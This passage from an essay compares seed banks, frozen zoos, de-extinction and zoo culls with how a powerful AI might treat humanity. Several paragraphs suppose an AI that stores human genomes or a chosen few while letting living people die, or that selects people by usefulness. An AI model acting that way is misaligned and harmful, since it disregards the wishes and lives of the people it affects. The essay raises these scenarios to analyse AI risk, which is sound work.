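The IUCN SSC's 2016 guidelines avoid most of the philosophical dispute by focusing on a new organism's purpose. They describe the term "de-extinction" as misleading and use "proxy" instead. Under the guidelines, the legitimate purpose of a proxy is to restore ecological functions that were lost with the original species. The guidelines do not endorse making proxies, and a few animals in an enclosure do not meet their standard of conservation benefit, even if the animals are useful for research or education.

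Anyone planning a release has several conditions to meet:

- The project should have a positive ecological justification, since even the best release brings some risk.
- Planners should consider living species first. One of these could often fill the same role with less expense and more predictable results.
- The original threats to the species should be absent from the site or under control.
- Local communities should give prior informed consent, with special effort to obtain approval from indigenous peoples.

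The dire wolf does badly by these criteria. It lived among mammoths and giant ground sloths, which are now extinct, and the Canid Specialist Group notes that the grey wolf now occupies its place in the ecosystem. Davinack and Daniels distinguish several things that a project might restore, including the lineage, the genetic variety, the traits, the ecological function and the whole community of species. Restoring one does not imply restoring another, and Colossal has at most restored some of the traits.

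In a written reply to the guidelines, Colossal said that the grey wolf already fills the dire wolf's ecological role and that the company had no plans to release its animals, which live on a secure 2,000-acre preserve. It claimed a technical benefit, saying that the same methods had produced four cloned red wolves, which belong to a critically endangered species. It also said that the private investment had not come out of existing budgets for wolf recovery. The company called its animals "proxy dire wolves" throughout the reply and accepted that significant genetic and physical differences from the original were "inevitable", but it maintained to the press that it had brought the dire wolf back.

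### Who decides that a revival is complete

Colossal could choose between these descriptions because no living dire wolves remained for comparison. Similarly, if an AI stored people and let the living ones die, no one would be left to object if it called a revival complete by a standard the stored people would have rejected.

Several of the standards that biologists use would be easy for an AI to meet. By the lineage view, a child grown from a frozen human embryo is fully human, regardless of who raises it or what language it speaks. By Colossal's standard, a few key traits might be enough, which would allow the kind of facsimile Soares fears. The IUCN's test of function makes sense for a grazing animal in a damaged grassland, but for people it would depend on what function they had for the AI. If the AI had kept them because they were interesting or useful to study, any population that remained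 so would pass.

Most people would probably also want to preserve their languages, skills, friendships and institutions, which pass from one generation to the next as the crane's route does. An AI would have a far better record of human culture than biologists have of crow calls, so it might be able to teach the people it revived much of that culture. But it would choose what to teach, and people raised that way would be poor judges of what was missing, just as a captive crow cannot know which calls its wild ancestors gave.

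An agent that was kind in Christiano's sense could avoid this by asking people, before it stored anyone, what they would accept as a return. Many might answer that they would rather not be stored at all. People who run seed banks don't need to ask that question, and an AI that preserved people in the same spirit might not think to ask it.

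## Whether storage takes the place of protecting living populations

Revival rarely works and seldom brings back everything, so most species depend on their living members. Critics of seed banks and frozen zoos worry that having a backup makes people take less care of those members, a problem economists call moral hazard. A government with a species' cells in a freezer may find it easier to approve a road through the last forest where the species lives.

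*Anticipating and suspending*, a study of the politics of freezing living material, grants that cryobanks can keep options open, but argues that they often help people put off decisions, and that they soften the effects of a catastrophe instead of stopping the events that lead to it. It draws on Breithoff and Harrison's fieldwork at the Frozen Ark, where scientists once thought of the collection as a passive store but came to see it as material for reviving species. People may be more tempted to rely on a store that seems more useful.

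The rival view is that storage brings in extra money and gains time. *iPSC Technology*, a review of stem-cell methods, calls the Frozen Ark approach a "Plan B" and says it does not substitute for preserving species. *De-extinction technology and its application to conservation* describes biobanking and conservation biology as growing together. The Wellcome Trust and the phone company Orange helped pay for Kew's seed bank and would probably not have spent the same millions on nature reserves.

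Critics argue that a store does harm if it takes money that would have protected habitat, or if it leads someone to allow damage they would otherwise have refused. Either could happen without the other.

### A plan to freeze whole forests

The argument over whether storage can take the place of protecting living populations is older than most of today's stores. In October 1991 the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford heard Paul Ehrlich and Edward Wilson tell a meeting at the California Institute of Technology that a quarter of all species could vanish in half a century. A year later, in *Saving the "library of life"*, Benford (1992) proposed to sample threatened ecosystems and freeze all the samples without first working out what they contained. He estimated that doing this for the tropical rainforests would cost about $2 billion for a century.

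*Salvaging the library of life* (Benford, 1993) proposed using trained local workers to collect samples from forests. There are far too few taxonomists, the biologists who classify species, to catalogue a forest before it is destroyed. The workers would fog trees with insecticide, gather what fell and store it in liquid nitrogen, which sold for 25 cents a litre at the time. They would sample one stand of 100 trees in every 100 square kilometres. At $1,000 a tree, including a century of storage, covering a million square kilometres would cost $1 billion. Benford suggested raising most of this through debt swaps, in which a poor country's creditors cancel debt in return for spending on conservation.

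Benford addressed the objection that salvage would weaken the case for protecting living nature. He replied that the two are funded separately, since a city that cuts its zoo's budget does not send the savings to Africa to protect gorillas. He also expected the sight of scientists freezing whole forests to alarm the public into doing more.

Benford's reply about funds is weak, because conservationists were already using debt swaps to buy forest. He answered that reserves pay landowners while sampling pays workers, so the programmes would appeal to different groups. That might help politically, but cancelling a debt to fund one programme leaves nothing from that debt for the other. Little has come of his hope about public alarm either. San Diego's store has grown from about 300 species when he wrote to some 1,300 now, and few people outside conservation seem to have noticed.

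He also suggested sending samplers with all legal logging operations, which would give local people an interest in controlled logging. Some of the samplers would then earn their living from the logging.

Benford's plan kept alive at least one species in each genus, a group of closely related species, so that future biologists would have eggs and wombs to work with. He never claimed that freezing could replace living nature. His standard is still low, because applied strictly to the big cats, it would let people keep only lions alive and store tigers, leopards, jaguars and snow leopards as frozen samples.

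Another early critic, Sally Shelton (1993), responded to a magazine account of Benford's plan with *Natural history specimen salvage*, a message to a mailing list for museum conservators. She asked what data anyone would have, since the labels would give only the place each sample came from. She doubted that Benford understood either collections or sampling.

The sampling would also have missed many of the species most in need of storage. Each stand represents 10,000 hectares, so a randomly placed stand has about a one in 1,000 chance of falling inside the range of a species confined to ten hectares. The freezers would have held mostly widespread species, which are usually the last to disappear.

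### A snail in the way of a coal mine

Sometimes the organisation that destroys a habitat also pays to keep what lived there. *Powelliphanta augusta*, a carnivorous land snail, lived only on a ridge at Mount Augustus on New Zealand's South Island. Solid Energy, a state-owned company, wanted to mine the ridge to reach coal worth about NZ$400 million. In 2006 the conservation minister, Chris Carter, approved moving the snails against his own department's advice, according to the NZ Herald, which put the whole population at around 500.

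The Independent later reported that the company's project had moved about 6,000 snails, so the estimate available in 2006 had missed more than nine in ten. Conservation staff released about 4,000 in another part of the mine and kept 1,600 in chillers at 10°C.

In 2011 a faulty probe registered one chilled container as too hot, and the cooling unit lowered it to zero. About 800 snails, half of the captive stock, died and one survived, according to Mongabay's *800 nearly extinct giant snails freeze to death in conservation center* (2011). A few months earlier, the project had reported that at least one group of released snails looked capable of sustaining itself, according to Scoop's *Native land snail update* (2011).

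The snail still depends on the chillers. RNZ's *DOC spends hundreds of thousands to care for snails* (2025) reported that just under 2,000 were in captivity and that up to 10,000 snails and eggs had been released over the years. The mine has taken almost all of the snail's original ten-hectare habitat. The Department of Conservation's *Sex life of rare snail revealed* (2025) credits captivity with saving the snail from extinction and says the department has established new wild populations. The department will keep the captive stock until it is confident that the wild snails will survive, and hopes to release most of it within about five years.

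Scientists outside the department are less hopeful. Black and Dearden (2025) write that, for unclear reasons, the snails could no longer survive where the company put them back, and that more weeds than native plants grew there. The two accounts may partly describe different sites. Progress would be slow in any case, because the snails take about eight years to mature and lay only about five eggs a year.

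By 2011 Solid Energy was paying about NZ$125,000 a year for the captive snail programme, according to the NZ Herald. At that rate, the value of the coal would have covered more than 3,000 years. But Solid Energy collapsed in 2015 with almost NZ$400 million of debt, and the Department of Conservation had to find money for the snails. The department spent more than NZ$411,000 in the four years to 2025. Bathurst Resources, which now owns the mine, does most of the replanting.

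The snails therefore began with extra money, as the defenders of storage would predict, but ended up competing with other species for a public budget. The Taxpayers' Union, a lobby group, complained about this when it obtained the figures. Hilary Aikman, an adviser at the department, replied that the department spends similar amounts on other critically endangered species. An AI that moved people into shelters while its industry used up the Earth would be making a promise much like Solid Energy's, but no government could take over if the AI stopped keeping it.

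This case comes closest of any here to showing that storage caused damage. Aikman told RNZ that paying for the snails was part of the company's permission to remove the habitat. A conservation minister would presumably find it harder to approve a mine if the snails had nowhere to go, since he would be approving an extinction outright. But he might have approved it anyway for NZ$400 million of coal, and the record doesn't show what he would have decided if nobody had offered to keep the snails.

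### A toad below a dam

The Kihansi spray toad is bright yellow, about two centimetres long, and gives birth to live young. Scientists found it in 1996 in a Tanzanian gorge, where mist from waterfalls kept a few small wetlands cool and damp. *Monitoring the Prevalence and Distribution of Chytrid Fungus* (Mtui, Haule and colleagues, 2026) reports that within a few years a hydroelectric dam upstream had cut the river's flow from an average of 16 cubic metres a second to 2. The wetlands dried out, and the population fell from about 20,000 to fewer than 1,500 by mid-2001.

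In November 2000 biologists took 499 toads to zoos in the United States. The World Bank, which had backed the dam, paid for the collection, according to the Wildlife Conservation Society's release *Kihansi Spray Toads Make Historic Return to Tanzania*. The bank also paid for sprinklers to imitate the lost spray. *Kihansi Spray Toad*, an account by the IUCN's Conservation Planning Specialist Group, says the sprinklers started nine months late.

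The sprinklers worked. By June 2003 the gorge held close to 18,000 toads, according to the count used in *Archival mitogenomes identify invasion by the Batrachochytrium dendrobatidis CAPE lineage* (Sewell, van Dorp and colleagues, 2024). American zoos had by then kept a backup colony for more than two years. This could have given Tanzania and its partners an easy excuse to turn the water off, but they went on repairing the habitat.

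A skin fungus then killed almost all the wild toads within months. It was new to the gorge, since 107 amphibians collected there between 1998 and 2002 showed no trace of it. Sewell and colleagues used DNA from toads that died in 2003 to identify the strain, and concluded that its arrival caused the extinction in the wild. The IUCN declared that extinction in 2009. Other amphibians in the surrounding mountains carry the same strain without falling ill, and the researchers suggest that a stable environment helps them tolerate it. The dam may therefore have contributed by weakening the toads, though its damage had been largely repaired. The species survived only because zoos kept toads, of which they had more than 5,000 by 2009.

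Since 2012 keepers have released about 24,000 toads into the gorge, nearly two-thirds of them bred in Tanzania, and few have survived. In February 2022 a team put 1,000 into ten mesh cages in one of the wetlands to test whether released toads were starving. The team gave toads in nine cages extra food, gradually reducing it over six months, and gave those in the tenth none. About 93% of the toads were dead after four months and 98% after six, whether or not they had been given extra food.

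That made hunger an unlikely cause. Mtui and colleagues found the fungus in the preserved bodies and in 32% of all their samples, including some from three other kinds of frog that looked healthy. These frogs probably keep the fungus circulating, so clearing it from the gorge would be very difficult. The researchers still favour further releases, partly because a few toads bred in the cages and might in time adapt.

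CPSG gives an undated estimate of 50 to 100 Kihansi spray toads in the wild and over 12,000 in captivity. Even 100 wild toads would be fewer than one for every 200 released. Amphibian Ark's *Progress of the Nectophrynoides asperginis program* does not class the toad as secure in the wild.

Storage saved the toad from a disaster that habitat repair could not prevent. For the snail, storage was one of the conditions for allowing the disaster to happen. Both species survive because people kept them in captivity, and both still depend on their keepers, after more than 25 years for the toad and about 20 for the snail.

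### A wild buckwheat and a lithium mine

Regulators sometimes require a mining company to collect seed from rare plants that its mine will destroy. Whether this is a fair exchange depends partly on what the law requires for the plants still in the ground.

Tiehm's buckwheat, a wildflower, grows only on about ten acres (four hectares) of lithium-rich soil in Nevada. The Australian company Ioneer wanted to mine the lithium, and its early plans would have destroyed a large part of the wild population. Ioneer paid researchers at the University of Nevada, Reno, to study whether people could grow the plant from seed and transplant the seedlings.

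The US Fish and Wildlife Service listed the buckwheat as endangered in December 2022, and Ioneer redrew its plans to avoid the plants. The Bureau of Land Management approved the mine in October 2024, although it would disturb about a fifth of the protected habitat around them, and conservation groups sued. Ioneer's work on seedlings did not resolve the dispute, because the law protected the wild plants whether or not someone could grow more of them. The New Zealand minister, by contrast, had enough discretion to accept captivity as a solution.

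### Freezers and weaker rules in the United States

The strength of that American law is now in dispute, and some officials have brought de-extinction into the argument. On 7 April 2025, the day Colossal presented its dire wolves, the interior secretary, Doug Burgum, wrote on X that de-extinction could be a "bedrock for modern species conservation". He compared the endangered species list to the Hotel California, because species enter it and hardly ever leave, and called for innovation in place of regulation. That week he also told his staff they could pick a favourite species and call Colossal.

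Ten days after the post, the Fish and Wildlife Service and the National Marine Fisheries Service proposed to delete their definition of "harm". The Endangered Species Act forbids harming a listed animal, and the definition includes habitat damage that actually kills or injures wildlife, for example by preventing animals from breeding or feeding. The Supreme Court upheld the definition in 1995. Without it, a company that felled the trees an endangered owl nests in could argue that it had not harmed the owl, as long as nobody touched the bird.

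There is good reason to doubt that the dire wolf caused the proposal, despite the suggestive timing. The agencies argued that the definition did not match the best reading of the Act, and cited a 2024 Supreme Court ruling that judges need not defer to an agency's interpretation of a law. President Trump had also ordered agencies in January 2025, before the wolves appeared, to look for rules that burdened energy production. Burgum's remarks are evidence that officials use de-extinction to defend a policy they already wanted, but not that the policy would have been different without it.

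Federal cell banking also began before this policy. *Millions of Endangered Species Samples Could One Day Be Stored*, Knudson's article on Colossal's plans, describes a wider rise in biobanking that includes a project the nonprofit Revive & Restore announced with the Fish and Wildlife Service in 2023. The project has since frozen material from the Mexican wolf, the Sonoran pronghorn and other animals. In 2024, under President Biden, the agency tightened several of the Act's rules. It has banked cells both while strengthening protection and, a year later, while proposing to weaken it, which suggests that politics rather than storage decided the rules.

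Storage plans have since become much more ambitious. In February 2026 Colossal announced a BioVault inside Dubai's Museum of the Future. The vault would hold samples from up to 10,000 species, starting with the 100 most imperilled. Ben Lamm, the company's chief executive, called such vaults "a true backup plan for life on Earth". The company plans ten worldwide.

In June 2026 Colossal's nonprofit foundation agreed with the Fish and Wildlife Service to collect, sequence and preserve genetic material from the 1,662 domestic and 638 foreign species listed under the Act. The journalist Matthew Phelan reports that Colossal will make the genome data free to everyone. The company has not explained whether or how it might make money from the frozen cells and tissue.

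Some of the money clearly wasn't diverted from other conservation work. The United Arab Emirates invested at least $60 million in Colossal, and an investor who expects a return would hardly have put the same sum into protecting American wetlands. The foundation has raised $100 million in donations since late 2024. It is harder to tell what those donors would have done otherwise, but some might have given to another conservation charity.

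The bigger danger is probably in the federal budget. Phelan notes that the resources for each listed species have fallen by roughly half, and describes the partnership as promising to fill the gap. Most of that gap is in work a freezer cannot do, such as managing land, controlling invasive predators and enforcing the law. If Congress came to believe the vault had filled the gap, storage would have taken the place of protection, even without taking any money from it. Brian Nesvik, the agency's director, says the aim is to complement existing conservation tools. Matt James, who runs Colossal's foundation, sounds more resigned to losing vulnerable species when he speaks of recording them "before they're lost".

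International bodies have left most of these choices to governments. In October 2025, IUCN members meeting in Abu Dhabi adopted the organisation's first policy on synthetic biology, the deliberate redesign of living things through their genes. It calls for caution and for assessing each use individually. Members narrowly rejected a separate motion for a moratorium on releasing genetically engineered wild species. Neither vote binds governments, so an interior minister can still treat a frozen sample as a reason to protect living populations less.

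### What the same money would do for living species

Joseph Bennett and colleagues (2017), in *Spending limited resources on de-extinction could lead to net biodiversity loss*, estimated what governments would give up by conserving revived species. They chose 11 extinct species from New Zealand and five from the Australian state of New South Wales. They predicted the cost of conserving each one from the cost of conserving living species with similar needs. They left out the cost of creating the animals.

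Both governments already ranked their conservation projects by how much each was likely to achieve for its cost, and funded as many as the budget allowed. Adding revived species to such a list means some living species lose their funding. The table gives the main results and a break-even share calculated from them.

| | Extinct species conserved | Living species the same money could conserve | Break-even share |
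|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | 11 | 31 | 35% |
| New South Wales | 5 | 42 | 12% |

If none of the money for the five Australian species would otherwise have gone to living species, the state gains five species. If all of it would have, the state loses 42 species to gain five. The break-even share, meaning the largest part of the money that could come out of work on living species without a net loss, is therefore 5/42, or 12%.

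People who accept these figures can still disagree because they make different assumptions about where the money comes from. A critic who assumes a fixed conservation budget sees large losses, while Colossal sees a gain because, it says, its investors' money did not come out of existing budgets. Bennett and colleagues found that private sponsorship could even help living species, because killing rats to protect a revived bird also protects other species nearby. But they calculated that the same money would achieve more if spent directly on living species.

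The study is about de-extinction, which is expensive, but seed banking can cost as little as 1% of what it costs to protect a plant species in its habitat. The money that protects one species could therefore store 100. Even if only 15% of those ever returned to the wild, roughly the rate for banked species that have vanished from it, the seed bank would appear to save 15 species for every one that a reserve saved. A budget office that counted species this way would close the reserves. But this calculation leaves out what it takes to re-establish a plant, and it assumes that there will still be somewhere to plant the seeds. Even honest, well-run storage can draw money away from habitats if it looks like a bargain by a measure that ignores most of what a habitat does.

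### Whether a backup changes people's minds

Moral hazard could also work through public opinion, if voters who hear that scientists can restore a species stop worrying about losing it. In a 2018 survey by the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, about two-thirds of adults said that using a closely related species to bring back an extinct animal would be taking technology too far. But people who disapprove of the technology can still feel less urgency about preventing extinctions because it exists.

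Researchers have tested a similar worry about climate change, that people will cut emissions less if they hear of a technical remedy. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016), in *Knowledge about aerosol injection does not reduce individual mitigation efforts*, told some of their more than 650 German participants about a proposal to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, then gave all of them the chance to spend real money on reducing emissions. Those who had heard about the spraying spent more, perhaps because such a drastic remedy made the problem seem more serious. Benford had hoped that freezing whole forests would have the same effect.

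*The influence of learning about carbon dioxide removal (CDR) on support for mitigation policies*, by Victoria Campbell-Arvai and colleagues (2017), found some support for the opposite view. American participants who read about ways to take carbon dioxide out of the air tended to see climate change as less of a threat, which in turn lowered their support for cutting emissions. A frozen zoo is probably closer to carbon removal than to spraying particles, because it promises to undo the damage and sounds fairly harmless, so hearing about one may be more likely to reassure people than to alarm them. This is a guess based on climate research, and people may feel differently about animals.

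Surveys like these could also miss the people whose opinions matter most. One minister overruled his department to let the coal company move the snails, and a few officials in Washington drafted the proposal on "harm". A backup might give such a person an argument for weakening protection even if it didn't change the average voter's opinion.

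## Keeping a species without keeping its members

A seed bank can work as intended even if nearly every plant it samples dies. Kew's collectors take seed from 50 parent plants where they can, and if a bulldozer clears the site a year later, the species is still in the vault. Staff use up 50 seeds at a time to check whether the rest are alive. Conservationists accept these deaths because they want the species to continue, and every species continues by replacing its members. Kindness in Christiano's sense means giving existing weak agents some of what they want, so it is concerned with the members. A person can have either attitude without the other. An AI that had only the conservationist's attitude might take great care to preserve humanity while doing very little for the people now alive.

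### Whether a species matters apart from its members

The best-known argument that people owe something to species themselves comes from the American philosopher Holmes Rolston. *Duties to Endangered Species* (Rolston, 1995) describes a species as a lineage that passes through individuals and outlives them. Rolston thinks the species, as a type, matters more than the individuals that are its tokens. When one Chapman's rhododendron dies, another grows in its place, but the death of the last one ends a lineage millions of years old. Rolston calls this "superkilling". He admits that a species has no feelings or preferences, which is why an ethics built around persons has trouble accounting for it.

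Some events harm individuals but help their species. *Rolston, Duties to Endangered Species (1985)*, a set of teaching notes from the College of Charleston, lists examples from an earlier article by Rolston. Predators kill elk but improve the herd, and a forest fire kills aspens but clears ground for new ones. Rolston also argued that officials already treat species as if they mattered. In US national parks, for example, officials let hundreds of elk starve every year, but they would not accept the same losses among grizzly bears, even though the bears would presumably suffer no more than the elk.

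Rolston values the process by which species form and change, and he thinks it can continue only in the habitat that shaped them, so he does not advocate storage. He writes that zoos "only lock up a collection of individuals". By his standard, a jar of frozen seed saves only a resource or a souvenir. A keeper who agreed with him would want large wild populations under natural selection and would accept many deaths as part of the process.

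In *Why Do Species Matter?* (1981), Lilly-Marlene Russow denied that species matter in themselves. She tested the usual reasons for saving them against difficult cases. If variety were the reason, each new strain of laboratory rat would make the world more valuable. If ecological role were the reason, it would be hard to explain why anybody values Père David's deer, which spent centuries in parks. She argued instead that people admire particular animals. "We do not admire the grace and beauty of the species Panthera tigris," she wrote, but that of the tigers we meet. In her view, a rare animal seems more precious because people seldom see one.

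In *Appreciating the Forest from the Trees* (2023), on the blog of the American Philosophical Association, Jay Odenbaugh and Levi Tenen reply that rare sightings can't explain the special value an endangered animal seems to have, since a wolverine may be just as hard to see and doesn't seem to have that value. They think a species can be beautiful over and above its members, as a piece of music is over and above its notes. People see only some of a species' members, but they also see only part of the moon at any time and still find it beautiful. The fewer members a species has, the larger the part each one plays, so seeing one of the last is like hearing the closing notes of a performance.

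Either view would be alarming if a powerful AI held it about people. If an AI admired humans as Russow says people admire tigers, it could be satisfied with a few fine examples, and might value them more once the others had gone. If it admired the species as a whole, it might find the end of humanity moving. The philosophers were explaining why people value wild animals, and did not claim that beauty is all that matters in ethics. But neither kind of admiration gives the admirer a reason to find out what the animals want.

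### Sacrificing individuals for the whole

Tom Regan, an American philosopher, argued in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983) that many animals have rights as individuals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics*, his test is whether an animal is a "subject-of-a-life", meaning that it has perceptions, beliefs, desires, memory, a sense of the future and an identity that lasts over time. Regan held that any such animal has a right to respectful treatment, so others may not use it merely as a means to an end.

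Regan supported saving endangered animals, but for the sake of the individual animals. In a passage reprinted in *Tom Regan on Endangered Species* (2012), he says that poachers and people who destroy habitat violate the rights of each animal they harm, whatever the size of the population. He worried that campaigns for endangered species teach people that harm matters only when the victim is rare, which may lead them to think that trapping common animals raises no serious moral question.

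He had a harsher phrase, "environmental fascism", for the view that individuals may be sacrificed to the good of the natural community. The philosopher J. Baird Callicott had defended a strong form of this view in 1980, holding that only the community of living things was valuable in itself and that its members mattered for what they contributed to it. People would then have a duty to kill a deer whenever that protected the whole. Critics pointed out that humans are members too, so the same reasoning would justify killing people. Callicott eventually revised his theory to give individuals value of their own.

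Callicott's revised theory puts duties to older and closer communities before duties to newer and more distant ones, and stronger interests before weaker ones. The first principle protects people from human environmentalists, but an AI that adopted it might find that its closest community consisted of other AIs. The second principle would protect people better, because their interest in staying alive is stronger than an AI's interest in slightly faster growth, and the theory generally lets this principle override the first.

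In *The Land Ethic*, Callicott writes that conservationists as such are not concerned about the pain or death of individual wild animals and plants. The exception is a species with so few members left that each one is vital. Biologists looked after each of the last 18 black-footed ferrets for this reason, and this protection weakens as a species recovers. With more than eight billion people alive, the exception would not cover anyone until nearly everyone else was dead.

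The two attitudes conflicted on San Clemente Island, off California, where feral goats had stripped the vegetation. Keegan (1994), in *Ecology of Feral Goats Eradicated on San Clemente Island, California*, attributes the listing of four plants, two birds and a reptile as threatened or endangered to the goats. The US Navy, which runs the island, began removing goats in 1972, when a survey found 11,000. It later proposed shooting the remaining animals from helicopters. The Fund for Animals, an animal welfare group, blocked the shooting in court, caught goats with nets and found homes for them across the country, according to Oklahoma State University's *San Clemente Goats*. The Pentagon let the group trap about 3,300, the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. By April 1991 the Navy had eliminated the last 263, partly by using "Judas" goats, which wear radio collars and lead hunters to the rest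 of the herd.

By then the goats, which had developed into a distinct breed on the island, were rare. A man working to save the breed told the Los Angeles Times (1991) that only about 100 were left in the country. People had rescued thousands of goats without securing the breed, presumably because the new owners wanted pets and had no reason to breed San Clemente goats with each other. A seed bank does the opposite, preserving a species without saving the individual plants.

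### Shooting one owl to save another

The northern spotted owl lives in old forests near the Pacific coast of North America and has been listed as threatened in the US since 1990, at first mainly because of logging. It now also competes with the barred owl, a larger and more adaptable relative that spread west across the continent during the twentieth century. In an experiment reported in 2021, researchers led by David Wiens of the US Geological Survey shot barred owls in some areas and left them alone in others. Spotted owls declined by 0.2% a year where barred owls had been shot and by about 12% a year elsewhere, a rate that halves a population in less than six years.

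In August 2024 the US Fish and Wildlife Service adopted a plan to protect spotted owls by allowing trained shooters to kill up to about 450,000 barred owls over 30 years in Washington, Oregon and California. That is about 15,000 a year, less than half of 1% of the barred owls in North America. Only a few thousand northern spotted owls remain, so the full plan would kill dozens of barred owls for each one now alive. In October 2025 the Senate voted 72 to 25 against a resolution to cancel the plan, which animal welfare groups were also challenging in court. Some timber companies' representatives wanted to keep it because logging plans in Oregon relied on it.

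If species are what count, the case for shooting barred owls is strong. It would barely affect them as a species, and without it the spotted owl could disappear from much of its range. But Rolston thinks people have no duty to prevent natural extinctions, and it is unclear whether this one would be natural. Biologists suspect that settlers helped barred owls spread west by suppressing fires and planting trees on the plains. If the spread was natural instead, people's duty to the spotted owl, on Rolston's view, would cover the damage from logging but perhaps not the competition from barred owls. On Regan's view, how the barred owls arrived doesn't matter, because if owls have rights, barred owls have the same rights as spotted owls.

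A movement called compassionate conservation tries to bring concern for individual animals into conservation. Arian Wallach and colleagues (2018) set out its four principles in *Summoning compassion to address the challenges of conservation*: first do no harm, individuals matter, include all wildlife, and aim for peaceful coexistence. They object to routine killing as a conservation tool. Animal Ethics, an advocacy group outside the movement, argues that preserving biodiversity for human purposes is unacceptable when it harms animals.

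Matt Hayward and colleagues (2019) replied in *Deconstructing compassionate conservation* that the approach is often not compassionate, because an introduced cat or fox that is spared may go on to kill many native animals. They also accused the movement of choosing its examples from large, charismatic mammals. Their first argument has force even for someone who cares only about individuals, since it counts the animals the predator will eat. It applies less well to the owls, because barred owls harm spotted owls mostly by taking their territories, and for many years the plan would kill far more barred owls than the number of spotted owls it could save. Anyone who defends the plan therefore has to give weight to the species itself.

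### Animals that a breeding programme does not need

Zoos keep individual animals alive and care for them, but some zoos kill healthy animals to manage a population. On 29 July 2025, Nuremberg Zoo killed 12 of its 43 Guinea baboons. Their enclosure had room for 25 adults and their young. The zoo said that contraception had not worked well enough, that it could not release the animals, and that it had found no suitable home for them. It had turned down offers from other institutions for various reasons. The baboons belonged to a European breeding programme that aims to maintain reserve populations of threatened species for possible release.

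Protesters chained themselves to the enclosure, and some people sent death threats to the staff. A year later prosecutors had received nearly 800 criminal complaints and were still investigating, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *Hunderte Anzeigen* (2026). The zoo had 31 baboons, again more than the enclosure was built for, and had recorded nine births since the killings. It said it had no urgent need to act because the group's social structure was intact, but that it would have to remove animals again if the group grew too large and nobody would take them.

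Zurich Zoo killed ten healthy geladas, grass-eating monkeys from Ethiopia, in March 2026. blue News' *Zurich Zoo kills ten healthy monkeys* (2026) reported that the group had grown to 48 and fights were becoming more common. The zoo had placed six others elsewhere the previous autumn. Blick's *Zoo Zürich tötet 10 Affen* reports that the zoo chose only animals that could contribute nothing to preserving the population, and gave their bodies to researchers, who wanted organs such as the teeth, testes and digestive tract. The director, Severin Dressen, said that Europe's geladas need to breed to stay genetically stable in the long term, and that breeding is also a basic need and holds their groups together.

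His second reason, the welfare of individuals, is a serious one. But the alternative, fewer births, would have spared the ten, though it would have somewhat weakened the population's structure. It is hard to know how common such killings are because zoos rarely publish figures. In 2014 the head of the European Association of Zoos and Aquaria told the BBC that European zoos might kill between 3,000 and 5,000 animals a year to manage space.

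An AI that kept a managed population of people would face the same decisions as zoos about whom to keep. It would have far more room than Nuremberg Zoo, so crowding might never arise. The danger is that it might choose people as the zoos chose animals, by what each could add to the group.

### Laws and charities for individual animals

The protesters at Nuremberg also drew on an established human attitude, and the law partly supports them. Germany's Animal Welfare Act forbids killing an animal without a reasonable ground. Slaughter for food, hunting, fishing, disease control and ending an animal's suffering all count as reasonable grounds. Prosecutors now have to consider whether a shortage of space does too.

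The German rule closely matches Christiano's view that people kill weaker creatures for a real gain but not for a trivial one. It is good evidence for that view because it protects common animals as much as rare ones. The permitted grounds are also a warning, since farmers and slaughterhouses kill tens of billions of land animals a year worldwide, mostly for food that many buyers could replace.

People also pay to help individual animals. The American Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals takes in more than $300 million a year, mostly from donors, which exceeds Christiano's millionth of world output, about $114 million. Americans spent about $150 billion on their pets in 2024, more than governments worldwide spent domestically on biodiversity and landscapes in 2023. But much of that buys companionship, and pet owners decide where their animals live, whether they breed and often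 when they die. American shelters still kill about 600,000 dogs and cats a year, including some healthy ones that nobody adopted.

### What each attitude would do with people

In September 2024 the University of Southampton announced that Peter Kazansky's team had stored a complete human genome in a disc of glass similar to quartz, as a precaution against extinction. The team used a very fast laser to make tiny structures inside the glass, whose positions and optical properties encode the data. The university says that a disc can hold up to 360 terabytes and survive for billions of years. The disc containing the genome is in an archive in an Austrian salt mine.

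The designers considered that whoever found the disc might be another species or a machine, so they engraved it with a visual key showing the chemical elements involved, the four letters of DNA and how chromosomes fit into a cell. The university said nobody can yet create a human, an animal or a plant from genetic information alone. Kazansky hoped other researchers could use the method to build a lasting store from which complex organisms might be restored, if science ever allowed it.

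A human genome has about three billion letters at two bits each, so storing one takes roughly 750 megabytes. The genomes of all eight billion people would fit on about 17,000 such discs. An AI that made these discs and then let everyone die would have saved nearly all of humanity's genetic variety but none of its members. The table compares what would satisfy AIs with different attitudes.

| What the AI valued | What would be enough |
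|---|---|
| Information about humankind | Genomes and other records |
| The survival of the species | A breeding group, perhaps a few thousand people |
| Humanity as a wild lineage, as Rolston values species | Large, free populations, with most deaths left to happen |
| Fine or interesting examples | A chosen few |
| What existing people want | Everyone who wishes to go on living |

The figure for a breeding group follows the target of about 1,900 for zoo populations, which would be one person in roughly four million.

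Christiano's argument depends on the last row. Seed banks support the first two, because the people who run them protect kinds of plant and the information in their genes. They are not evidence for or against kindness, since a seed has no wishes for a keeper to respect or ignore. The $82.2 billion that governments spend on biodiversity and landscapes also goes mostly to species and places, so it supports the hopeful reading less than it seemed to. Animal welfare is better evidence for Christiano, because the sums that people give out of concern for the animals are smaller but still pass his threshold.

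The owls and the baboons are harder for him to explain, because they show which attitude officials followed when the two conflicted. In both cases officials had to choose because space was short, in the forest for the owls and in the enclosure for the baboons. An AI that could shelter everyone for less than a billionth of its resources would have much less reason to choose. But the Nuremberg zoo killed its baboons even though the city is prosperous and could presumably have afforded a larger enclosure.

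Most people want humanity to continue, along with their children and the places they know, so an AI that gave existing people what they wanted would also preserve the species. An AI whose only goal was to preserve the species could do so by storing frozen human cells, without protecting anyone alive today.
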